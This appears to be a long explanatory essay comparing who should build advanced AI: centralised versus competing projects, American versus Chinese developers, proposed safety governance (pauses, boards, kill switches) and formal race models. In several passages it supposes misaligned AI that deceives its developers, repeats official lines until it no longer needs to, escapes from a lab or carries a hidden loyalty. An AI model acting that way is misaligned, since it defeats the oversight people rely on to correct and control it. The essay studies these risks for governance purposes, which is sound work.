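Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right. She is also more afraid of a misaligned system with no competitors than of one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson argued that one responsible lab could save the others by sharing a solution to alignment, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or demonstrating that a careful company can still compete. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of having solved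 it. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors.

The urn calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of having one project. Labs use similar training methods, so if one builds a misaligned system the others may well do the same, in which case closing some of them wouldn't help much. A single project also draws from the urn many times, because it trains one model after another. But Davidson's argument for having several projects is weakest when superintelligence arrives. He thinks a good lab helps more than a bad lab harms at current levels of capability, but concedes that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world.

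Whoever builds an aligned superintelligence first also has to prevent others from building a misaligned one soon after. A 2026 criticism is that AI researchers overlook governments when they think about this problem, and join the company they trust most as if it could control the outcome. But a company could stop every other developer only by gaining power over the world's governments, which they are unlikely to allow. If this is right, even the most careful company depends on a state to keep others from building a misaligned superintelligence.

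The US government already has some of the powers it would need to stop AI projects at home. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might be able to use the Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it's unclear whether it could do this without Congress or the courts. These powers wouldn't stop a Chinese lab. A state can also shut down dangerous projects without running one of its own.

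Development would also be easier to stop by agreement if there were fewer developers, since fewer people would have to be convinced. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they acknowledge it could make a later halt simpler. The project could switch from building AI to building the technology needed to enforce the halt.

### Would one project be safer overall?

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralising AI development is probably bad on balance, and they caution against being very confident that it would be good. Their deciding reason is that it would concentrate power. They don't think it would reduce the risk of AI takeover much, because they expect it to intensify the race with China and think regulation could deal with much of the racing between American companies.

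They put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates, and say that they haven't modelled the trade-off. One commenter argued that their conclusion depends on this low estimate, since who controls AI matters only if people keep control of it. They replied that it would be unclear whether to centralise even if AI takeover were much more likely, because centralising could also increase that risk. This is a fair reply, but it defends only the claim that it is unclear whether to centralise. Someone who expects misaligned AI to be the main danger has less reason to accept their guess that centralising is bad.

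They would change their minds if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation of companies failed, or if China were unable to speed up. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than whether there is only one. A government could fail at regulating companies or at running its own project, and one that regulates companies badly would probably also run its own project badly.

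### Safety rules for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. She asks how it could reduce the danger if it did, and proposes seven features based partly on interviews with experts:

- rules for getting warnings to the project's leaders
- procedures for pausing
- a board with binding authority
- internal audits and a separate team that estimates risks
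- a division that follows rivals' progress and prepares for crises
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on how far AI may speed up its own development.

Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately. One designated person would carry out the order and would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior staff, and the board would have the final say. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying a system that US intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

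The project would also stop at fixed points: before and after the main phase of training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems. At each point the technical team would have to argue, with evidence, that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Congress would give the board its legal authority. Many companies already promise to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, but under this plan somebody outside the technical team could force a pause.

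Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety argument for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Leaders might not accept a long pause, since she also expects fear of foreign rivals to tempt the project into taking risks. Most of her proposals would also work for a regulated company, but only a single project could pause without giving a domestic competitor the lead.

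### Between a private company and a state monopoly

Several of the effects above come from having a single project, whoever owns it. A single project means less racing at home, fewer targets for thieves, fewer attempts that could go wrong, and no competitors to check the work. State control adds better security, the power to stop other projects, and perhaps more secrecy, and it is more likely to alarm Beijing. If the government nationalised one company and left the others alone, it might provoke China without ending the race at home.

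Forethought doesn't think that one project is inevitable. Rising training costs will push companies to merge, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, the market can support two projects. Governments can also get deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships. The main proposals combine ownership and the number of projects in different ways:

| Arrangement | Number of frontier projects | Who runs them | Main weakness on AI takeover |
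|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated companies | Several | Company managers | Rules may lag behind the technology |
| Central training body | One trains models, many companies adapt them | A closely monitored organisation | Racing with China continues |
| Open Global Investment | One or several | Companies with shareholders around the world | Investors may push for speed |
| Public-private partnership | Usually one | Companies and officials together | Officials may adopt the company's view of the risk |
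| US government project | One | Officials | A hurried race with China |
| International project | One | A contractor that answers to several governments | Slow decisions and harder security |

Forethought suggests that regulated companies would stay independent but could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Some critics say that rules this strict amount to centralisation. Davidson disagrees, because several companies would still have the technology and no single project would control it. The approval rule could provide much of a single project's protection against AI takeover if the regulator were willing to refuse approval. Bostrom worries that no ordinary regulatory process could keep up with a rapid takeoff.

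In the version with a central training body, one organisation would be limited to doing the expensive first stage of training and testing the result for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt its models and sell access to them. Davidson and Hadshar like this because it removes the domestic race to train bigger models while limiting the power of the body that trains them. Companies could still compete carelessly over how they adapt the models, and adaptation can introduce dangers that the earlier tests would not reveal.

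Bostrom's Open Global Investment model keeps development in one or more companies and encourages people and governments everywhere, including rivals of the United States, to buy shares. A single foreign country might own up to 20%. The host government would write the safety rules and could stop a company from developing more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom argues that foreign investors would have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it. He admits that shares wouldn't be enough to persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI projects today, but they might help persuade them if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

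Bostrom does not say whether one company would be better than several. He notes that when several compete, a company that refuses to build something harmful may lose the business to another. A government that keeps the promise not to nationalise gives up one way of taking control of a reckless company in an emergency, and would have to rely on its power to halt the work.

A public-private partnership would give the government a role in the company without a full takeover. Bostrom mentions government representatives inside the company, an oversight board, and regular meetings with senior officials and technical experts. Defence contractors already work under similarly close supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a larger partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together. An international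 agency would check each country's AI regulation, and countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. This would give the partnership some power over developers in non-member countries, which a purely American project would lack.

Forethought's international project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and countries that chipmaking depends on, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to train its models. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, including what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of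 the founding members. Each founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres and hold part of the encrypted model weights.

A project shared between the United States and its allies could combine more countries' resources into a longer lead than a purely American project would have, and reduce the pressure to build dangerous military AI. But Forethought also warns that bureaucracy could make the project incompetent enough to cause an AI takeover. America's allies could block a deployment, but the draft treaty doesn't list starting a new training run among the major decisions, and a model could escape before anyone votes to deploy it. The allies could still restrain training through the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds majority, or by using the kill switches.

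Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the feasible alternatives. But in a footnote to its *An international project to develop AGI*, the writer reports having become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. Companies have strong reasons to fix failures that customers notice, but much weaker reasons to look for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop obeying. The case for government control is strongest if that second kind of failure is the one to expect.

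## Arguments about country, the United States or China

The comparison so far has mostly involved American companies and the American government. Many people who want the United States to win the race think a Chinese developer would be more dangerous, but not always for the same reason. One participant in a LessWrong discussion had heard the same person give AI takeover as the main worry about China on one occasion and Chinese values on another. Another participant attributed about 40% of the extra harm from a Chinese win to AI takeover and 60% to a worse future under Chinese control.

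Worries about AI takeover and human takeover need different evidence. A Chinese lead makes AI takeover more likely only if Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to lose control of their systems. How the Chinese Communist Party would use systems that obeyed it affects the risk of human takeover instead.

### How many people work on misalignment

One non-American supporter of an American lead argues that Western researchers have described most of the risks from misaligned AI and proposed most of the solutions. Far fewer people in China seem to understand those risks deeply, so a leading Chinese project would probably put less effort into preventing AI takeover. The writer thinks part of this gap reflects the West's general lead in AI research. If so, the gap may shrink as Chinese AI improves.

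A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion about the Chinese Communist Party and the US government, saw little sign that China had government institutes that test advanced models, as Britain and America do. The contributor also saw little sign of famous Chinese scientists warning about extinction, lab employees resigning over safety, or labs publishing detailed plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and suspected that most Chinese "AI safety" research was about reducing false answers and stopping models from saying anything politically incorrect. Another contributor cited a 2024 report by the organisation Concordia AI as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, sometimes including extinction, though much less prominently than Americans do.

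Chinese officials have since become more explicit. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator has mentioned loss of control since 2024, and that Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In November, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs cautions that the *Qiushi* article didn't call for a slowdown and that some may read it as the journal's own view.

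The same writer has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to fully train itself. If the writer is right, party theorists may now worry more about misalignment than do the engineers who would have to detect it.

### Why a Chinese lead would probably be narrow

China is behind, so if it took the lead, it would probably be only slightly ahead. Developers in both countries would then rush and have little time for difficult alignment work. An American developer is more likely to have a large lead, which it could use to slow down at the crucial moment. The supporter of an American lead who makes this argument admits that the developer might not slow down.

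This argument is about how close the race is, and a narrow American lead would cause the same rush. The LessWrong participant who divided the harm into fifths noted that a Chinese win is correlated with a close race, and that a close race by itself probably makes AI takeover more likely. The argument does not apply when a Chinese developer is compared with an American developer with an equally narrow lead, which leaves only the difference in safety research.

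The size of the lead still matters to anyone deciding which policy to support. As one contributor to the 2025 discussion pointed out, people are more likely to be choosing between an American lead over China of six to twelve months and one of three to six months. They rarely face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China. When the choice is about the length of the lead, what Americans would do with the extra months may matter more than how a Chinese project would behave.

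People who favour a large American lead have some reason to think Americans would use it well, because safety advocates in the United States have more influence over American labs and officials than over Chinese ones. They also hope Beijing would take American warnings more seriously if the United States were far ahead, since a country that calls for a halt while it is behind seems to be making excuses.

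But events in 2026 count against this hope. The United States was ahead when Anthropic called for slower AI development, and The Straits Times reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the call as a Cold War tactic. President Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said that people have to watch it and be careful.

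A Chinese lead might be safer than it looks. If China got ahead, the state would probably have centralised its AI developers by then, which could reduce racing inside the country and leave more time for safety. The supporter of an American lead raises this point but thinks the effect is fairly weak and that centralisation would cause other problems. The effect could be larger than that, because China has dozens of contenders to merge and the United States has about three. However, the race with the United States would continue, and China would have a lot to lose by slowing down just after taking the lead.

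### A party that fears losing power

Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, has given some people a reason to trust China more on AI takeover. In 2025, he told Patel, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, that party leaders are very afraid that somebody, whether abroad or inside the party, will use AI to take power from them.

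Shih's main evidence was a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and cybersecurity and sits on the seven-member committee at the top of the party. Ding said that China should invest in AI but shouldn't go all out without knowing where the brakes are. Shih expects the party to give people in government agencies and companies the job of stopping AI systems if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut down its AI systems, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. He inferred this from how the party treats other companies and didn't claim to know of such a team at DeepSeek.

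The LessWrong essay on a Chinese lead, discussed at the start, concluded from Shih's account that someone with a low opinion of the party should trust it more to stop a rogue AI. The essay's reason is that rulers obsessed with keeping power won't tolerate a machine that could take it from them.

The party's willingness to make sacrifices for control makes this plausible. Shih says the party would accept slower growth, and even deaths, rather than lose power over the banks or let scientists become more independent. Preventing AI takeover may require a government to shut down a profitable and popular project, and one LessWrong commenter couldn't say that the United States was more likely than China to do this.

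But Shih was mostly describing a fear of people. When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek shut down its AI, Shih gave the example of AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could control it. Similarly, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, is mainly concerned that hostile forces will use AI to make fake propaganda, such as a video of Xi saying something he never said, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) also treats China's AI race as inseparable from preserving party control.

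Censors would notice a model that openly disobeys, but a misaligned model planning a takeover would have good reason to repeat the party line until it no longer needed to. Shutting down a model also works only on copies that the company runs itself, and Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

The fear of losing power could also make the party want stronger AI. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the party might realise AI can enforce loyalty better than human officials. Chen predicts that countries whose algorithms find and strike targets faster will have the advantage in war. Shih himself says that Xi cares about technology because he wants to beat the United States, and that the government will help DeepSeek get chips. So the party would probably stop a system it recognised as a threat, but it has strong reasons to keep building until then.

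### Would bad news reach Beijing?

The LessWrong essay cites Chernobyl as a reason to doubt that officials inside Chinese companies would stop a dangerous model. An official who reports a problem risks being seen as a troublemaker who slowed the race, so he might ignore it or settle for a superficial fix. An engineer who found a model deceiving its developers would have to tell the party privately, since the state has punished people for publicly revealing real problems. The warning would help only if the right person received it, understood it and wanted to act.

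Shih thinks information does reach China's top leaders. People who lectured to the Politburo told him that the leaders' questions afterwards weren't staged. But interest groups close to the leadership find experts who will say what suits those groups. The leaders also sometimes ignore expert advice that they believe. During the pandemic, according to Shih, they accepted that American mRNA vaccines were better but allowed only Chinese vaccines, to help domestic manufacturers. They could likewise believe a warning about China's best AI model and not act on it.

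It would also be hard to change Xi's mind. Senior leaders used to debate policy with colleagues of equal rank, and occasionally overruled the party's general secretary. Xi has moved most decisions into small groups in which nearly everyone ranks below him, and Shih says nobody dares to disagree. Xi could have a model shut down quickly if he believed it was dangerous, but if he had decided that it was safe or that the country needed it, probably nobody could make him reconsider.

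An American whistleblower can go to journalists, Congress or the courts. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thought the world would be less likely to hear about dangerous incidents in China, citing the Chinese Communist Party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Someone replied that top labs publish little in either country, so they are equally opaque. That may be true of their research, but the public often learns about reckless behaviour from employees and reporters, who face much greater danger in China.

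But publicity alone doesn't stop a model. The LessWrong essay points out that Americans keep telling pollsters they distrust AI, yet by mid-2026 Congress hadn't passed any of the bills that might have made AI meaningfully safer. Politicians might feel able to intervene only after a public outcry, and by then a capable model could already have escaped.

Early warnings will probably be ambiguous and disputed. More people can examine and publicise them in the United States than in China, which seems a real advantage. China can act faster once the danger is obvious to its leader, but a misaligned system clever enough to take over might never let it become obvious.

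### Which checks survive without people to carry out orders

For a human takeover in the United States, a president or company chief executive would have to overturn a democracy. In China, a small group already rules without competitive elections, so the main thing AI could do is make that group's rule permanent.

Even Xi has needed other people's cooperation. Shih says that as a local official in Fujian, Xi spent an unusual amount of time with military officers and built a dormitory for them, because he knew he would one day need the army's support. About 30 years later, some of those officers were generals commanding important units. Xi promoted several of them and has recently purged some.

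He also needs ordinary officials to believe that Beijing is watching. Shih describes a billionaire who needs a bureaucrat to approve a fake invoice so that he can move money abroad. The bureaucrat refuses because he expects to go to jail if he agrees. But if he thought nobody was in charge in Beijing, he might take a $100 million bribe and approve it. Shih thinks that even a week or two of such doubt could cause a financial crisis.

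If Xi had loyal AI soldiers and officials, he wouldn't have to win over generals or frighten bureaucrats. He might not even have to worry about what happens after he dies. Shih says that Xi has no succession plan, and that naming a successor has historically gone very badly for the successor. After Mao died, other party leaders purged his wife within weeks. An AI bureaucracy that kept obeying a dead ruler's instructions would give rivals no opportunity for such a purge.

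A would-be dictator faces more obstacles in the United States than in China because of American courts, elections, journalists and state governments. But these checks rely on people, and some would remain more effective than others if AI replaced federal employees and soldiers.

A court can rule that a president's order is illegal, but the ruling has no effect unless people obey it. If the president's AI systems put his orders first, judges have no force of their own to make them comply. Journalists depend on leaks from people inside the government, and an AI workforce wouldn't leak unless someone had designed it to report abuses.

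Elections are harder for a president to control because state and local officials run them, so he couldn't just replace the people who count the votes with his own AI. But an election removes him from office only if the forces that guard the government accept the result.

Federalism may be the protection that holds up best, but it requires more than high local spending. Patel notes that provincial and local governments account for about 85% of government spending in China, compared with 50% for state and local governments in the United States. Shih explains that this makes China look more decentralised than it is, because since 1994 Beijing has collected the most important taxes and returned some of the money to provinces that do what it wants. American states raise their own taxes, elect their own governors and have their own police. A state that also controlled its own AI systems could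 still refuse to cooperate with an illegal order. If every state used a model that secretly or openly obeyed the president, this protection would disappear too.

Keeping humans involved in military decisions might preserve some of these checks. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to this, but VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on an AI's recommendations unless the limits were clear. Requiring human involvement also does little to prevent a coup if the only human involved is the US president or Xi, or if that leader can easily replace the others.

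### Aschenbrenner's case for American primacy

Mateusz, who studies the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, says two essays from 2024 did the most to spread the belief that the United States must win it. One was by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a fuller argument about China.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might allow a country to find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

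Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with this advantage could use AI to examine every citizen for signs of dissent, and robotic police and soldiers to make coups and rebellions impossible. Past dictatorships eventually ended, but this one might not. He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a society that can discover and correct its mistakes. A party with permanent control could prevent its mistakes from ever being corrected.

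His argument also covers AI takeover. If the democracies were two years ahead, they could spend perhaps six months of that lead on making superintelligence safe. If they were only two months ahead, he expects that they would keep racing. He doubts that a treaty could replace a large lead, because either country could gain so much by secretly breaking it. Once America had clearly won, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

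Part of this argument is harder to apply now because the American lead in late 2026 is about four to nine months, much less than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. Under the deal he proposes, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs, so American primacy might stop the Chinese Communist Party from dominating the world but leave it free to use AI to make its rule over China permanent.

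Mateusz separates four claims that supporters of the race tend to combine:

- Some form of AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage first.
- The United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it is the best American strategy even after rivals react.

Someone can accept that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance and still reject the race. Mateusz particularly doubts that the United States could get a decisive advantage soon. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Its advantage over China is much smaller. To impose American values on China in a morally acceptable way, it might need an unprecedented advantage.

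These examples are more reassuring about a government that cares how many people it kills. A ruthless dictator or a misaligned AI could accept deaths that an American government wouldn't. Mateusz makes the related point that an AI system might be able to take over or wreck civilisation without being able to give one country reliable control of the world.

### Repression at home and aggression abroad

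Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese lead. One of Amodei's critics replies that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people and doesn't make that government a threat to other countries. Amodei concedes that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression. The critic thinks outsiders should ask whether China is aggressive, and warns that American weapons built for defence may look like preparations for an attack. China would then build weapons in response, and both countries would be in more danger.

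A permanent dictatorship in China would be a human takeover affecting more than a billion people, but it would be a different catastrophe from a permanent dictatorship over the whole world. The Chinese Communist Party's public goals don't amount to a plan for world domination. Mateusz found in early 2025 that AI was one of the party's many priorities and that the party seemed mostly interested in particular applications of it.

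Taiwan is the obvious reason to doubt that the party's ambitions are only domestic. Shih believes that Xi sincerely wants to unite Taiwan with China but isn't willing to take a very large risk to do it. Xi hadn't invaded in his first 12 years in power, and Russia's failure to conquer Ukraine quickly has probably made him more cautious. But he is cautious because he fears an invasion would fail. Superintelligence could remove that fear, so his restraint so far is weak evidence of what he would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

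People outside both countries may not find American dominance comforting either. The LessWrong essay cites a Gallup poll in which both the United States and China had negative net approval around the world. American courts and elections mainly protect Americans. If another country lost all its power to the United States, its citizens would have no vote for the president who controlled their country.

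The person who started the 2025 discussion, who is neither American nor Chinese, asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's AI. One American replied that intellectuals in the United States at least argue about whether to put America first, while the Chinese people he had talked to were puzzled that a country would do anything else. He based this on only a few conversations.

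### What a permanent ruler might do

Even some supporters of an American lead don't expect life under a permanent Chinese dictatorship to be terrible for most people. The writer quoted earlier thinks the average person might be fairly well off, and that the party might allow more dissent once nobody could overthrow it. This is speculative, as the writer admits, since authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control even when secure. The writer worries most that the party would prevent future moral progress by suppressing the disagreement that has led people to care about groups they once ignored.

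One contributor to the 2025 discussion expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally than the United States would. Another replied that Xi has spoken against "welfarism" and usually prefers to support industry rather than consumers. The second contributor also thought the repression in Xinjiang was a bad sign for how the party would treat people if it controlled everything.

Surveys of ordinary people do little to resolve whether the United States or China poses the greater risk. In one survey of about 1,000 people across several countries, roughly 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. One of the researchers warned that online surveys on such abstract questions are notoriously unreliable. People who reach the top of a government also aren't a random sample of its citizens.

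Judging how bad a human takeover would be in each country means comparing a Chinese dictator with an American one. People arguing about moral progress often compare a Chinese dictatorship with a democratic America instead, but America would also lose its free press and competing ideas if a president or chief executive used AI to seize permanent power. American pluralism makes a takeover less likely, but it doesn't obviously make the result better if one happens anyway.

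### American checks may erode

Some LessWrong commenters think it is naive to expect an American leader with superintelligence to give power back. Presidents get elected partly because they are good at seeking power, and a democracy can become a dictatorship. One commenter thought that an obedient Chinese superintelligence might be no worse than one under the current US administration. Even a contributor to the 2025 discussion who preferred the United States said that Trump was trying to weaken the rule of law.

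The race could speed up this decline. Mateusz warns that it might concentrate power in a small group of officials and AI developers, corrupt their values and damage the democracy they set out to protect. Fear of China could give a president a good excuse for secrecy and for control over the leading companies, so a policy that made a Chinese takeover less likely could make an American one more likely.

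Elections could still reverse the damage. The same contributor argued that American politics would change quickly if AI transformed most people's economic position, and that the country would have several chances to change direction before anyone locked in the long-term future. China would probably have fewer such chances. This depends heavily on timing, because the next presidential election is in November 2028, and an intelligence explosion that began and ended before then would leave the current president in office throughout.

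American institutions would have to weaken a great deal for the United States to lose its advantage over China. A president who has weakened the courts and intimidated some journalists still has to deal with Congress, the states and an election, while Xi has no comparable opponents. The American advantage is therefore probably still large, but it depends on how many of these institutions can still resist once AI can replace the people they rely on.

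### The four developers compared

| Developer | Effects on AI takeover | Who could seize power | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company outside state control | More safety researchers and public scrutiny, but domestic racing | Chief executive | The government, other companies, employees |
| US government | Less domestic racing if it runs the only project, but more secrecy and a more intense race with China | President | Congress, courts, states, voters |
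| Chinese company under party control | Fewer safety researchers and many domestic rivals, but the party can order a halt | Xi or someone else in the party | The party could stop a company leader, but few could stop Xi |
| Chinese party-state | Less domestic racing and a fast halt if Xi is convinced, but bad news may not reach him | Xi or his successor | Other senior officials and officers, while he still needs them |

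An American company outside state control probably poses the lowest risk of human takeover, because its chief executive and the president can obstruct each other. This is true only as long as the government can stop the company and the president doesn't control the model.

One LessWrong commenter would rather trust the heads of American AI companies than the Chinese Communist Party. Another contributor praised Sam Altman's support for a universal basic income and Dario Amodei's hopes for curing diseases, but admitted that these could be insincere. Good intentions would not limit these executives' power, however. The US government may also control the leading company well before superintelligence is developed, in which case the realistic alternative to the party may be the president.

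The head of a Chinese company has much less chance of seizing power than an American chief executive, because the party can overrule him and has long experience of controlling powerful people. He could still try to build a secret loyalty into the company's models. Officials looking for banned political content might miss it, since a secretly loyal model need not produce any. An official who supervised the company for Xi might have an even better opportunity, because he would have political connections as well as access to the model. Shih claims that the party fears usurpers within its own ranks, so this risk is more than theoretical.

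If the party-state took over the company, the risk of AI takeover would probably change more than the risk of human takeover, since Xi could already give the company orders. Merging several Chinese companies would reduce the domestic pressure to race, but would also put one chain of officials between the engineers and the only person able to order a halt.

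## Race models and the size of the lead

Many of the arguments about China and about merging American projects depend on the idea that a longer lead leaves more time for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this idea into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and other researchers have since extended the model.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 therefore has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, which harms every team equally.

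Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it dislikes losing to that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are only two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but precautions reduce its lead, and the follower can overtake it by taking fewer of them.

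If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing any level below 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The follower therefore chooses a level just below 0.4, and the leader has to give up some safety to stay ahead.

This stops when the leader's safety level reaches 0.4. The follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower no longer gains by undercutting. The leader has no reason to cut safety further, because it is already winning.

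More generally, if the leader's safety level is s, undercutting pays when s − lead > s × (1 − enmity). This simplifies to s > lead ÷ enmity, so the leader can be this safe and no safer:

**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

**chance of disaster = 1 − leader's safety**

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
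| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which is a very pessimistic view of alignment. The model measures the lead relative to the slowdown from taking precautions, not in months. A lead of 1 is just large enough to offset the slowdown from going from no precautions to full precautions.

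If full precautions took 20 months of extra work, the current American lead of four to nine months would be roughly 0.2 to 0.45 of that time. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would be about 60% with a four-month lead and 10% with a nine-month lead. If full precautions took five years, those chances would rise to about 87% and 70%. Nobody knows how long the work would take, so it is unclear whether a lead of several months is enough.

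### Where the developer's identity matters

The model uses the same equations for companies and governments, so the developer's identity matters only if it changes the values put into them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies these equations to competing firms.

The most obvious of these is the lead, which pooling chips could lengthen and theft could shorten. Having more competitors also tends to shorten it, because the best two of many teams are usually close in capability. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five, if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and enmity is 1.

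Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but with two teams only the follower's affects the result. The leader would rather win than lose to a less careful rival, however friendly it feels towards that rival. If the United States leads, how safe it can be therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory. A country that expects the winner to rule it permanently has an enmity close to 1, so fear of a human takeover can make an AI takeover more likely.

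This supports Davidson and Hadshar's worry about how Beijing would react to a US government project. Selling shares to rival countries, as Bostrom proposes, could reduce enmity.

Beliefs about the danger matter too, although the original model assumes that everyone knows the true risk. If the follower underestimates every risk by a tenth, a 60% chance of disaster looks like 54%. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower then thinks undercutting is worthwhile until the leader's safety level falls to about 0.29. The real chance of disaster rises from 60% to 71%, even though the leader understands the danger perfectly. If Chinese developers take misalignment less seriously than American ones, their misjudgment could increase the risk even if an American developer wins.

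In this calculation, a leader that underestimates the danger does no extra harm, because as long as it sees some risk, it makes its AI as safe as its lead allows. Real leaders probably wouldn't be so careful. A company that thought the danger was small might use a comfortable lead to build a better product instead.

### Luck, secrecy and desperate followers

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if all capabilities are public. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a strong reason to skimp on safety. Without information about capabilities, a team can't tell whether doing so would help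 it win.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only makes winning more likely. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the formula approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

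Races are usually more dangerous when small differences in capability decide the winner, because a small sacrifice of safety is then more likely to change the result. If the rivals in such a race are hostile, it is safer for each team to know only its own capability. When luck matters a lot, the race is safer if capabilities are public, because a team that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

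This complicates the choice between a company and a government. Companies advertise how good their released models are, while a government would probably keep more secret. Openness may be safer while progress is uncertain. But if an intelligence explosion made a lead of a few weeks decisive, publicity about a close race could be very dangerous. Even then, secrecy would make it harder for rivals to slow down together, because they couldn't see each other's progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports this result from a related model.

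Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. Each team then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions hold back only that team but benefit everyone. This seems more realistic, since a misaligned model could escape from the second-place lab before the leading lab finishes.

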